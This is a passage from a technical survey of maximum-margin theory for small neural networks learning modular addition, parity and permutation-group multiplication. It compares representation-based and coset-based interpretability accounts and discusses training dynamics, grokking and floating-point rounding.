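u_a = s x·R(a)y, v_b = s y·R(b)z and w_c = s x·R(c)z, with s = √(d/(3|G|)).

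This is a much stronger prediction for large representations. S5, the group of permutations of five objects, has a representation of dimension 6. A neuron that uses only that representation still has 36 free coefficients in each of its three lists. If the neuron also has the rank-one form, three directions in six-dimensional space determine everything about it except its length. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* derives the same aligned, rank-one form for any finite group from the early part of training, without using the margin.

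The triangle shows how such a neuron multiplies. For the standard representation of S3, the factor s is 1/3. If x, y and z point from the center of the triangle to corners i, j and k, then u_a is 1/3 when a moves corner j to corner i, and −1/6 otherwise. Similarly, v_b is high when b moves k to j, and w_c is high when c moves k to i. If b moves k to j and a moves j to i, then ab moves k to i, so the neuron supports the permutations that move k to i, including the correct answer, and many such neurons together single out one permutation.

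Any three directions x, y and z give an optimal neuron, as long as u and v share y, u and w share x, and v and w share z. The vectors therefore do not have to point to corners.

### How much of the network each representation needs

The theorem states that every representation appears, but not how much of the norm budget each one takes. The shares follow from the ties between wrong answers, as in modular addition. Because all the weights τ(g) are positive, the logits of a maximum-margin network are again γ* times the one-hot list for the correct answer, plus a constant. In terms of characters, the one-hot list for the identity is

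(1/|G|) Σ d χ(g), summed over all irreducible representations including the trivial one.

For S3, the trivial character plus the sign character plus twice the standard character equals 6 at the identity and 0 elsewhere. The trivial character only adds a constant, so the network must produce each non-trivial character in proportion to its dimension d.

At the correct answer, the character itself equals d, so each representation must contribute an amount proportional to d² there. An optimal neuron of length ℓ supplies, on average, an amount proportional to ℓ³/√d. The cubed lengths of the neurons for one representation must therefore add up to a total proportional to d² · √d = d^2.5. This calculation gives the following shares:

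| Group | Dimensions | Shares of the budget | γ* | Sufficient number of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 1, 2 | 15%, 85% | 0.0236 | 18 |
| S4 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 3%, 15%, 41%, 41% | 0.0021 | 126 |
| S5 | 1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 0.4%, 12%, 12%, 21%, 21%, 33% | 0.00013 | 1,190 |

Here the largest representations get most of the weight-norm budget, whereas in modular addition every frequency gets an equal share. The sign representation in S5 gets less than half a percent. A network could omit it and have weights of almost the same size, but it would no longer have the maximum margin.

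### Groups that fail the condition

Morwani and colleagues report that the condition holds for permutations of up to five objects. S5 satisfies it only narrowly. For a five-cycle, which moves five objects around a circle, the sum is 1 − 8 − 8 + 14.7 ≈ −0.3. The condition fails for S6. Its non-trivial representations have dimensions 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 10, 10 and 16, and the sum for a five-cycle is 1 − 27 − 27 + 64 = 11.

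For such groups, the appendix of Morwani and colleagues describes a way to look for a certificate pair that uses only some of the representations and puts weight on only some of the classes. One solves two sets of linear equations, for the weights on the wrong answers and for the shares of the representations, and then checks that

- no weight or share is negative;
- no omitted representation has a higher average than the ones in use;
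- no omitted class contains a wrong answer with a higher logit than the ones already tied.

If a choice passes these tests, each neuron of a maximum-margin network still has a single representation, but not every representation has to appear.

S6 is a case of this kind. When 84 percent of the weight is on wrong answers that differ from the right one by two separate swaps, and 16 percent is on those that differ by one three-cycle or two separate three-cycles, only the representations of dimensions 5 and 10 are optimal. Networks that give 68 percent of their budget to the representations of dimension 5 and 32 percent to those of dimension 10 can satisfy all the conditions for a certificate pair. Their margin is about 20 percent larger than the formula in Theorem 9 would give for S6. A maximum-margin network for S6 therefore has no neurons for the sign representation or the representations of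 dimensions 9 and 16.

This makes the general prediction more complicated than the theorem suggests. Even for permutation groups, whether all representations should appear depends on the character table.

### Representations or cosets?

Researchers had already examined networks trained on S5, with ReLU activations instead of quadratic ones, and disagreed about what they found. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a network looks up the matrices R(a) and R(b), multiplies them in its hidden layer and then computes the character χ(abc⁻¹) for every answer c. In their main network, 119 of the 128 hidden neurons used the four-dimensional standard representation, seven used the sign representation, and two were always off. Deleting the part of the hidden layer that encoded the matrix of ab in the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

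Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup with 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6 but reached a different conclusion. Their account uses subgroups, which are subsets of a group that are themselves groups, such as the permutations that leave object 1 in place. Multiplying all elements of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset, such as the permutations that move object 1 to place 3. They found that nearly all neurons had input weights that were almost constant on the cosets of some subgroup, and concluded that the network identifies the product by working out which cosets contain it.

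"Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets" found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except for the one-dimensional sign representation. It argues that neurons concentrate on particular representations only because lists that are constant on cosets tend to do so. It also points out that S5 has 156 subgroups but only 7 irreducible representations, so the two descriptions cannot match one to one.

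Stander and colleagues then altered the networks to test their account. If it is right, a neuron should signal only whether the two inputs' contributions cancel, so the sign of their sum should not matter. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which ignores the sign, lowered the average loss on S5 from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 percent.

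Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that the two observations are compatible and that neither implies the other. The list of values of the standard character of S5 uses a single representation, but has a unique peak at the identity and so is not constant on cosets. Conversely, a list that is 1 on a coset and 0 elsewhere always contains the trivial representation and at least one other. A list with both properties must have the form x·R(g)y, where y belongs to a finite set of vectors that the matrices R(g) permute. Examples of such sets are the three corners of the triangle for S3 and five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions for the standard representation of S5.

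The neurons that Wu and colleagues found in trained networks have the lists b·R(a)q, −q·R(b′)r and −b·R(c)r, where a and b′ are the two inputs, c is the answer, and b, q and r are the three vectors. These lists have the rank-one form of an optimal neuron in the margin theorem, except for two minus signs, which cancel in the product of the three lists. The vectors b and r come from the finite set, and all neurons in one circuit share the vector q.

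The agreement is notable because the networks had ReLU activations and biases, which the theorem does not cover. But the theorem does not predict the cosets. For S3, neurons that point to the corners of the triangle have lists that are constant on cosets. Taking all 27 combinations of corners, pairing each neuron with one that has the signs of v and w reversed, and adding sign neurons with the right share of the budget gives a maximum-margin network. The construction of Morwani and colleagues has the same margin, but it uses two perpendicular axes instead of the corners. At least one of these axes does not pass through a corner, so some of the lists are not constant on any cosets.

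The difference probably comes from the activation function. A squared activation expands into products, and the unwanted ones can cancel exactly for any choice of perpendicular axes, but ReLU has no such expansion. Wu and colleagues show that a circuit avoids this difficulty if it has a neuron for every pair of vectors from the finite set. Changing the inputs only rearranges the terms of the sum, so the circuit treats all inputs alike with any activation function.

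### How well do these accounts explain whole networks?

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by turning them into short proofs of a network's accuracy. Their program builds an idealized network that follows the account exactly, and calculates a lower bound on the correct answer's lead for each input. It then bounds how far the real logits can differ from the idealized ones. If the difference is smaller than the lead, the real network must get that input right. If an account misses something important, the difference is large and the proof gives a poor bound on accuracy.

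For 100 networks trained on S5, the results were as follows:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Circuits built from permuted vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets alone | 0% | not given here |

The guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4 percent, but it was at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks and zero for roughly half. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions in translating the coset account into a proof, so the zeros for that account are weaker evidence against it. They also repeated the alterations of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not fit, and saw changes in the same direction. Stander and colleagues' experiments therefore do not strongly support the coset account.

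In many of the networks without a useful bound, some neurons of a circuit were missing or the shared vector q varied between neurons. Networks in which q varied had a higher loss and larger weights than the others. Wu and colleagues suggest that their training had stopped at a poor local minimum. One would also expect a higher loss and larger weights from a low normalized margin, though Wu and colleagues did not measure the margin. All 100 networks had neurons with a single representation, so this feature of the maximum-margin solution seems to appear even when the neurons do not fit together in the best way.

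### Trained networks use fewer representations

The representations found in trained ReLU networks do not match the prediction of Theorem 9. In 50 runs on S5 with different random starting weights, Chughtai and colleagues most often found two representations, typically sign and standard. No run learned the 6-dimensional representation, which has the largest share in the maximum-margin network. These runs do not test the theorem directly, because their activation, penalty and training data all differ from the theorem's. But Morwani and colleagues found more neurons for the larger representations in their own run on S5, which used a squared activation and an L2,3 penalty.

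A network also loses fairly little margin by leaving out representations. The next table gives the largest normalized L2,3 margin that a wide enough network with squares can reach on S5 using only the listed representations. The values follow from the characters, as the shares above do. "Standard × sign" is the second 4-dimensional representation, which multiplies each standard matrix by the sign of the permutation.

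| Representations in use | Best margin as a percentage of γ* |
|---|---|
| Sign | 0 |
| Standard | 55 |
| Standard and sign | 78 |
| Standard × sign | 83 |
| Either one of dimension 5 | 79 |
| The one of dimension 6 | 75 |
| All six | 100 |

For modular addition with p = 71, a network with only one frequency has less than half a percent of the maximum margin. For S5, a network with a single well-chosen representation has 83 percent of the maximum. A weak bias toward larger margins might therefore rule out a single frequency for modular addition but not a small set of representations for S5.

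Standard × sign also ranks above the combination of standard and sign in the table. Similarly, Chughtai and colleagues found that standard × sign gave their ReLU networks better performance for a fixed weight norm, but the networks learned the standard representation much more often. Wu and colleagues explain this by the size of the circuits. The smallest set of vectors that the matrices permute has five members for the standard representation and ten for standard × sign. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair, so it needs 25 neurons in the first case and 100 in the second. Ranking the representations of S5 by the size of these sets matches the order of how often networks learn them, but ranking them by dimension does not.

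This explanation does not necessarily conflict with margin maximization. A network with only 128 neurons may not have room for the arrangement that maximizes the margin at unlimited width, and a different set of representations could give the largest margin at 128 neurons. Nobody has calculated that margin for these ReLU networks. The sign representation raises a similar question in S6. Stander and colleagues found at least two sign neurons in every network they trained, including those trained on S6, although the maximum-margin network with square activations has no sign neurons for S6.

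In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) lists the open problem of determining how likely a network with a given width and strength of weight decay is to learn each irreducible representation of a given group.

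## How close do trained networks come in the setting the theorems describe?

The theorems describe the networks with the largest margin, but they do not guarantee that gradient descent finds one. Morwani and colleagues therefore trained networks under the conditions the theorems assume. Each network had the activation from its theorem, more neurons than the theorem requires, and a penalty on the matching norm (L2,5 for parity on four bits and L2,3 for the other tasks).

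| Task | Hidden neurons | Sufficient number | λ | Steps | First and last learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 71 | 500 | 280 | 10⁻⁴ | 40,000 | 0.05, 51.2 |
| Parity of 4 bits out of 10 | 40 | 8 | 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Multiplication in S3 | 30 | 18 | 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 0.05, 1,638.4 |
| Multiplication in S4 | 200 | 126 | 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 0.05, 1,638.4 |
| Multiplication in S5 | 2,000 | 1,190 | 10⁻⁵ | 75,000 | 0.05, 12.8 |

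Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate to get the size of each step. Typical rates are well below 1, so values above 1,000 are extraordinary. For addition modulo 71, Morwani and colleagues doubled the rate every 1,000 steps until it was 1,024 times its starting value. For S3 and S4 they doubled it 15 times. They explain that the gradient of the loss shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident, so a fixed rate would almost stop training. If a step at twice the rate counts as two steps, the run on addition modulo 71 was equivalent to 32 million steps at the starting rate, and the run on S3 to 1.4 billion.

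### What the runs found

In every run, the normalized margin rose toward the theorem's value of γ*. Edelman and colleagues show the same curve for a second modulus, 23.

The weights also took the predicted form. For each neuron in the network for addition modulo 71, Morwani and colleagues measured the share of the input weights' Fourier power at the strongest frequency. With 35 frequencies and independent Gaussian starting weights, this share would average about 12 percent. After training, it was almost exactly 100 percent for all 500 neurons, compared with about 90 percent in a ReLU network trained with an ordinary L2 penalty. In the parity network, the longest neurons had no weight on the irrelevant bits and equal weights on the relevant ones, as the theorem describes. In the networks for S3, S4 and S5, every neuron ended with a single representation, and the larger representations had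 more neurons.

The neurons for addition modulo 71 were spread almost evenly over the 35 frequencies, with about 14 at each. This is weaker evidence for the theorem than it may seem. Multiplying every number in the addition table by the same nonzero number, modulo 71, only reorders the table, and the right multiplier turns any given frequency into any other. Neither independent random starting weights nor gradient descent favors any order, so each neuron is equally likely to end at any frequency, whether or not training maximizes the margin.

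The margin is a more demanding test. Suppose 500 neurons had equal length and each had a random frequency. The number of neurons at each frequency would typically differ from the average by about four, and some wrong answers would score closer to the correct one than others. This unevenness alone would limit the margin to roughly 93 percent of γ*. A network that gets closer to γ* must have longer neurons at the frequencies with fewer neurons.

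### Is a penalty of 10⁻⁴ small?

The theorem of Wei and colleagues connects training to the maximum margin only in the limit where λ goes to zero. A λ of 10⁻⁴ is not small relative to γ*, which is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ for p = 71. The general theory gives no useful guarantee at this λ, because Wei and colleagues' bound for approximate minimizers requires λ to be at most a constant times γ* divided by a power of the product of the number of examples and the number of wrong answers. Even if that power were only 1, λ would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

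For modular addition, however, a short calculation shows that the limit is unnecessary. Assume that the penalty is λ times the cube of the L2,3 norm, and write N for this cube, which is the sum of the neurons' cubed lengths. The penalized loss then has a lower bound that depends only on N:

1. On a single input, the cross-entropy is log(1 + Σ e^(−d_c)), where d_c is the lead of the correct answer over the wrong answer c. The exponential function is convex, so for a given average lead this sum is smallest when all the leads are equal. If d is the average lead, the cross-entropy is at least log(1 + (p − 1)e^(−d)).
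2. This expression is a convex function of d. Its average over all inputs is therefore at least its value at the overall average lead.
3. The overall average lead is the class-weighted margin that the proof of Theorem 7 uses, with equal weights on all inputs and all wrong answers. By that proof, it is at most γ*N.

It follows that

penalized loss ≥ log(1 + (p − 1)e^(−γ*N)) + λN.

A network reaches this bound only if the correct answer leads every wrong answer by exactly γ*N on every input, which makes it a scaled maximum-margin network. With at least 4(p − 1) neurons, such a network exists for every N. So at any given norm, a maximum-margin network has the lowest loss, and minimizing the loss further only requires finding the best scale.

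If P is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, the derivative of the bound with respect to N is λ − γ*(1 − P). Setting it to zero gives

1 − P = λ/γ*.

At N = 0, the network gives every answer the probability 1/p, so the equation has a solution with nonzero weights only if λ < γ*(p − 1)/p. Every global minimizer is a scaled maximum-margin network when λ is below this threshold, and has all its weights at zero when λ is above it.

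At p = 71 the threshold is 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, so the λ in the experiment was more than a fifth of the value at which the network would learn nothing. The formula gives 1 − P ≈ 0.22, so the global minimizer assigns the correct answer a probability of only 78 percent on every input and divides the rest equally among the 70 wrong answers. Its cross-entropy is 0.24, far from zero, although its normalized margin is exactly γ*.

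Because λ is not small, the penalty also rules out some other solutions. The next table gives the lowest penalized loss that different kinds of network can reach by rescaling their weights, with λ = 10⁻⁴ and p = 71. The lookup table is the version that is a KKT point without a penalty.

| Network | Cross-entropy plus penalty at the best scale | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| All weights zero | 4.26 | 1.4% |
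| Lookup table | 4.26, at scale zero | 1.4% |
| One frequency in the whole network | 3.50 | 5.4% |
| All frequencies evenly, one per neuron | 1.44 | 78% |

For the lookup table, and for any network whose neurons each divide their length equally among 21 or more frequencies, any increase in the weights adds more to the penalty than it removes from the cross-entropy. The lookup table's normalized margin is 7.8 × 10⁻⁵, and by the same calculation λ would have to be below 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ for it to keep nonzero weights. The weights of a network near such a solution would therefore shrink, whereas with a much weaker penalty the network might stay near it for a long time.

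### The power of the norm

These probabilities depend on which power of the norm the penalty uses. Morwani and colleagues write the penalty as λ‖θ‖^r but do not give r for their runs. In their plain-language account, Edelman and colleagues define the "L2,3 norm" as the sum of the cubed lengths, without the cube root, which suggests that r was 3. Li and colleagues, who extended the theorem to more inputs, write the penalty with r = 1.

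The power does not affect the form of the best network, because the maximum-margin network has the lowest cross-entropy at every norm. But it greatly affects the scale. With r = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁴, the best network for p = 71 would have a lead of 13.7 instead of 5.5 and give the wrong answers a total probability of less than 0.01 percent. The lookup table could then also lower its loss by growing.

The explanation for the rising learning rates fits this second case better. If the penalty is the cubed norm, the network for addition modulo 71 never becomes confident enough for its gradient to fade exponentially. Training may still have needed high rates, because at a rate of 0.05 the penalty changes the weights by only a few thousandths of a percent per step.

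### Parity and other groups

The same argument works for parity, where weighting all inputs equally also gives the exact maximum. If the penalty is the fifth power of the L2,5 norm, every global minimizer is a scaled maximum-margin network for any λ below γ*/2. The probability of the wrong answer is again 1 − P = λ/γ*, which is 0.16 percent for γ* ≈ 0.607 and λ = 10⁻³.

For S3, S4 and S5, the third step fails because equal weights on the wrong answers do not give the maximum margin. The symmetries of the multiplication table still give part of the result. If we replace a by gah⁻¹, b by hbk⁻¹ and every answer c by gck⁻¹, for any group elements g, h and k, the correct answer remains correct. Since cross-entropy is convex, averaging a network's logits over all these replacements cannot raise the loss. With as many neurons as Theorem 9 requires, another network with no larger norm can produce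 the averaged logits.

After averaging, the logit of the answer abg depends only on the conjugacy class of g. So in every global minimizer, wrong answers whose g is in the same class have equal logits, but those whose g is in different classes may not. Modular addition has a further symmetry, multiplying all the numbers by a common factor, which can map any wrong answer to any other, so all wrong answers have equal logits. S3, S4 and S5 have no comparable symmetry between classes.

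In S3, for example, setting the derivatives of the penalized loss to zero gives each wrong answer a probability proportional to its weight τ in the proof of the theorem. The weight is 0.150 for answers a swap away from the correct one and 0.275 for answers a three-cycle away. The correct answer's lead is therefore larger over answers a swap away, by log(0.275/0.150) ≈ 0.60, for any λ small enough that the network uses both representations. As λ goes to zero, both leads grow, so this fixed difference becomes smaller relative to them. At the λ of the experiment, the leads are 14.3 and 13.7.

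The following table gives the global minimizer for each of the five runs, assuming the power in the penalty equals the degree of the network.

| Task | Total probability of wrong answers | Smallest lead | Normalized margin as a share of γ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 71 | 22% | 5.5 | 100% |
| Parity of 4 bits out of 10 | 0.16% | 6.4 | 100% |
| S3 | 0.0004% | 13.7 | 98% |
| S4 | 0.005% | 12.3 | 95% |
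| S5 | 7.4% | 6.4 | 93% |

Besides having a different margin, the minimizer for S5 has no neurons for the representation of dimension 6, which takes up a third of the norm budget in the maximum-margin network. Adding such neurons would even out the leads over different classes, but at this λ it would reduce the cross-entropy by less than it would increase the penalty. They reduce the total loss only when λ is below about 4 × 10⁻⁸, less than a two-hundredth of the value in the experiment.

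This is hard to reconcile with the S5 run, where larger representations had more neurons. The penalty may have used the first power of the norm, in which case the minimizer would contain all six non-trivial representations. Or training may not have reached the minimum. The penalty shrinks unneeded neurons slowly, and a count of neurons includes short ones. The sum of cubed neuron lengths for each representation would help distinguish these cases, but Morwani and colleagues report only the counts.

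The results for modular addition and parity are simpler to interpret because the global minimizers have exactly the maximum margin. The margin's rise toward γ* is therefore evidence that gradient descent came close to a global minimum. No theorem guarantees that it will do so for networks of this size, and this evidence is the main thing the experiments add to the mathematics.

### What was already known?

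Much of what the theorems predict was already known when they appeared in November 2023. Nanda and colleagues had found single-frequency neurons that January, and Chughtai and colleagues had found irreducible representations in February. Morwani and colleagues present their theorems as an explanation of these observations. The explanation must agree with the observations to be right, but this is a weaker test than predicting a result that nobody had seen before.

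| Prediction for modular addition | Known before the theorem? | Evidence from the run with p = 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron has one frequency | Yes, for most neurons in a transformer | Measured directly |
| θ_u + θ_v = θ_w in each neuron | Yes, approximately, from Gromov's networks | Only through the margin |
| Every frequency appears | No; the transformer used 5 of 56 | Counted directly |
| The largest normalized margin is γ* | No | Measured directly |
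| All wrong answers tie, with the same lead on every input | No | Only through the margin |
| Cubed lengths add up to the same total at each frequency | No | Only through the margin |

The value of γ* is the most precise of the new predictions. The theorem proves that no network has a larger normalized margin, so the prediction could have failed only if the margin had leveled off at a lower value. This would have happened if training had ended at the lookup table, whose normalized margin is about a sixth of the maximum.

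A measured margin also tests the predictions that have only indirect evidence. If the normalized margin is 99 percent of γ*, the average lead over the wrong answers can exceed the smallest lead by at most 1 percent of γ*, because the average cannot exceed γ*. The wrong answers must therefore nearly tie on most inputs. Phases that do not add up, or cosines of unequal amplitude within a neuron, would also lower the margin unless they occur only in neurons with small weights. How strongly the runs support these predictions depends on how close the final margin was to γ*, which Morwani and colleagues plot but do not report as a number.

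The calculation for finite λ gives further predictions that a rerun with the cubed norm as the penalty could test. For p = 71, the trained network should assign the correct answer a probability of about 78 percent on all 5,041 inputs, with a cross-entropy of 0.24 and an L2,3 norm of about 22.9. Halving λ should halve the total probability of the wrong answers to 11 percent and leave the normalized margin unchanged.

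### Have other researchers repeated the experiments?

No one seems to have published an independent rerun of the margin curve for p = 71. The closest replication is by Li and colleagues, who ran experiments on three, four and five inputs. Their runs confirm the form of the weights in a new setting but do not test the value of γ*. As before, symmetry alone would produce the even spread over the frequencies.

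In *Grokking modular arithmetic can be explained by margin maximization*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues trained two-layer networks with quadratic activations on modular arithmetic and found that gradient descent tends to maximize the margin even without a penalty. Their theory normalizes the margin by the L∞ norm, so the result supports the general principle of margin maximization but does not test the value of γ* for the L2,3 norm.

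Gromov reported that gradient descent finds approximately his cosine solution, which includes the construction in Theorem 7 as a special case. But *Why Do You Grok?*, a theoretical study of grokking in modular addition, reports in a footnote that this did not seem to happen in its own experiments. Gromov trained without a penalty and on part of the table, so a failure to reproduce his result would not contradict the runs of Morwani and colleagues. It does suggest that training finds the cosine form less reliably outside their setting.

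*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* examines a network trained on a group of 21 elements in which the order of multiplication matters. Theorem 9 does not cover this group, because some of its irreducible representations need complex numbers. Even so, each of the 20 neurons shown had almost all its weight on one representation.

Wu and colleagues offer indirect support for the prediction that all inputs have the same lead. In their better ReLU networks for S5, the neurons in a circuit share a vector q, and they point out that this vector is one way to make the lead uniform across inputs.

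## How long does training take to approach the limit?

For addition modulo 71, Morwani and colleagues raised the learning rate a thousandfold during training, because the gradient shrinks as the network's predictions become more confident. Theorists have shown that, without weight decay, this slows training so much that the gap between a linear classifier's normalized margin and its maximum shrinks only like 1/log t after t steps, so halving the gap requires squaring the training time. With weight decay of strength λ, a network that starts from large weights begins moving toward a large margin after a time proportional to 1/λ.

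### Without weight decay

Soudry and colleagues proved that when gradient descent trains a linear classifier on separable data, the loss falls like 1/t, while the gap between the normalized margin and its maximum shrinks only like 1/log t. On almost every dataset, the direction of the weights also approaches its limit like 1/log t.

In one small example, gradient flow can be solved exactly. The two training examples are (1, 3) and (1, −1), both in the positive class, and the loss is the sum of e^(−q) over them, where q is the lead of the correct class. The direction (1, 0) has the largest normalized margin, which is 1. If gradient flow starts at time 1 from the weights (0.56, 0.27), the weights at time t are (log t + 0.56, 0.27). Because the second weight never changes, the angle between the weights and (1, 0) shrinks only about as fast as 1/log t.

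| Time t | Loss | Normalized margin | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻³ | 0.963 | 3.7% |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.981 | 1.9% |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.990 | 1.0% |
| 10²⁴ | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.995 | 0.5% |

A computer that took a billion steps of size 1 per second would need about 30 million years to reach the last row.

Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an image classifier. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, while the norm of the weights only doubled. The error rate on new images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 percent, but the loss on those images more than doubled, because growing weights make the classifier assign higher probabilities to its remaining wrong answers.

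A different loss function does not speed this up. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) compared losses with lighter and heavier tails. With a fixed step size, the exponential tail had the best rate in the family they analyzed. With a tail like e^(−u²), for example, their bound on the shortfall weakens to 1/√(log t).

Larger steps speed up the approach to the limit. If each step is divided by the size of the gradient, the weights keep growing by a similar amount per step. Nacson and colleagues proved that the shortfall in margin for a linear classifier with exponential loss then falls at least as fast as log t/√t. Ignoring constants, this rate reaches 1 percent after about two million steps, whereas 1/log t takes about 10⁴³ steps.

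Lyu and Li derived the corresponding rates for homogeneous networks of degree ν. If T is the sum of the learning rates over all steps since the network first fitted its data, the loss falls like 1/(T(log T)^(2−2/ν)) and the Euclidean norm of the weights grows like (log T)^(1/ν). The modular addition network has ν = 3, so increasing T from a thousand to a million raises the norm by only about 26 percent.

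These rates do not show how quickly the normalized margin approaches its limit, which may be a KKT point with a lower margin than γ*. The smoothed margin never falls, but for a long time it only roughly approximates the normalized margin. On the full table for p = 71 there are 352,870 leads, one for each wrong answer on each input. The two margins are guaranteed to agree within 10 percent only when the smallest lead reaches about 128, when the total loss is at most about 10⁻⁵⁰.

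Lyu and Li compared learning-rate schedules on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. After 10,000 epochs, the normalized margin was about 0.00018 with a constant learning rate and about 0.0012, nearly seven times as large, with a rate that rose as the loss fell. The schedule of Morwani and colleagues works in the same way, but the gain is smaller than the learning rates suggest. For p = 71, it raised T, the sum of the learning rates, from 2,000 to 1.6 million, but log T only from 7.6 to 14.3. Their runs also used weight decay, and the convergence rates do not apply to training with weight decay.

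### From fixed features to a large margin

A kernel method computes a fixed set of features from each input and learns only how to weight them. A neural network behaves like a kernel method as long as its weights barely change direction, because its output is then almost linear in the change in weights. The network's features are the gradients of its output with respect to the weights, evaluated at the starting weights.

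Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that a network can spend a long time in this state before it leaves abruptly. They multiplied a fixed set of starting weights by a large factor α, chose them so that the initial output was zero, and added the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² with the Euclidean norm. Gradient flow then goes through three stages:

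1. The weights are so large that a tiny turn changes the output a great deal. The network fits its training examples with almost no change of direction, and becomes the maximum-margin classifier for its starting features.
2. Weight decay shrinks the weights. They stay close to αe^(−λt) times the original starting weights, so their length falls but their direction hardly changes.
3. At time (1/λ) log α, the factor αe^(−λt) reaches 1. Tiny turns are no longer enough to fit the data, and the weights have to change direction substantially.

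For any constant c between 0 and 1, the kernel description still holds at time (1 − c)(1/λ) log α when α is large enough. By time (1 + c)(1/λ) log α, the weights are close in direction to a KKT point of the Euclidean margin problem. The transition is therefore short compared with the kernel phase before it. Squaring α or halving λ doubles the length of the kernel phase.

With α = 100 and λ = 10⁻⁴, the wait is 46,000 units of time, or 23 million steps at a learning rate of 0.002. Lyu and colleagues used this λ and learning rate for a ReLU network on addition modulo 97, trained on 40 percent of the pairs. At the standard starting scale, the network fitted its training pairs within a million steps, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed near chance. Accuracy on new pairs jumped to 100 percent after roughly ten times as many steps. Larger starting weights and weaker weight decay both delayed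 the jump. Without weight decay, the network still generalized eventually, but gradually.

The theorems do not cover this experiment, which has 97 possible answers and a ReLU network with bias terms.

| Setting | What Lyu and colleagues proved |
|---|---|
| Two classes, exponential loss, smooth homogeneous network | Kernel phase, then the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem |
| Regression with squared error, smooth homogeneous network | Kernel phase, then a KKT point of the smallest-norm problem |
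| Filling in a low-rank matrix from enough known entries | Also convergence to a global minimum, if training continues |
| Modular addition with cross-entropy | Nothing; experiment only |

Of the tasks in the margin theorems, parity is closest to the first row because it has two possible answers and its network is smooth and homogeneous. But Morwani and colleagues penalized a different norm for parity and did not start training from very large weights.

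The later phase can raise or lower accuracy on new examples. Lyu and colleagues trained a simple model on 256 examples with 100,000 coordinates each, of which three determined the answer. The kernel phase favored a large Euclidean margin, which spreads weight over many coordinates, and accuracy on new examples stayed low. The later phase favored a large L1 margin, which concentrates weight on a few coordinates, and accuracy rose to 100 percent. When they instead chose data that suited the Euclidean margin, accuracy started at 100 percent and later fell to nearly 50 percent.

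### How much data does each phase need?

A network with independent random starting weights treats the numbers from 0 to p − 1 as interchangeable symbols. Shuffling the rows, columns and answers of the addition table would not change how well the network learns it on average. A kernel method fixes its features before it sees any data, so the same features would have to work for all the shuffled tables, which have almost nothing in common.

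*Why Do You Grok?* uses this argument to prove a lower bound on error. If the training set contains less than some constant fraction of the p² pairs, the expected squared error of such a kernel method over the whole table is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. The theorem does not give the value of the fraction. It also applies only to squared error, and a network with a large squared error can still rank the right answer first. Whether the same bound holds for accuracy is an open problem.

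Networks need much less data to generalize after the kernel phase. *Why Do You Grok?* shows this for the network with squares, with a width of at least 8p that grows in proportion to p. If a solution fits n training pairs with an L∞-normalized margin within a constant factor of the maximum, its error rate over the whole table is at most of order √(p^(5/3)/n), up to logarithmic factors. The number of pairs needed therefore grows roughly like p^(5/3), and their share of the table shrinks like p^(−1/3). If the unknown constants are ignored, this share falls from 24 percent at p = 71 to 10 percent near p = 1,000, but only the trend is informative. Because the bound doesn't require the maximum margin, a network can answer new pairs correctly long before it reaches the limit.

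Measurements in the same study support the two-phase picture. The network's kernel features changed little while it fit the training pairs, and by orders of magnitude more afterward. Smaller starting weights removed the delay between fitting the training pairs and answering new ones correctly. When training covers the full table, this delay cannot appear in the accuracy, and the transition is visible only in the weights or the margin.

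### Rounding can stop training early

Lyu and Li trained a digit classifier with a growing learning rate, and its loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, which is too small for a standard 64-bit number. Rounding error disrupts ordinary training much sooner. The softmax calculation adds 1 to e^(−m), where m is the correct logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the wrong ones. Once e^(−m) is small enough, the computer rounds the sum to exactly 1, so the loss and the gradient for the correct logit both become zero.

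*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) lists the values of m at which this happens. The last two columns show where the two-example problem above would be at that point with the logistic loss, which is nearly the same as e^(−q) for large leads.

| Number format | m at which the loss becomes zero | Time t in the example | Shortfall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
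| 16-bit (bf16) | 5.5 | about 200 | 5% |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | about 12 million | 1.6% |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | about 7 × 10¹⁵ | 0.7% |

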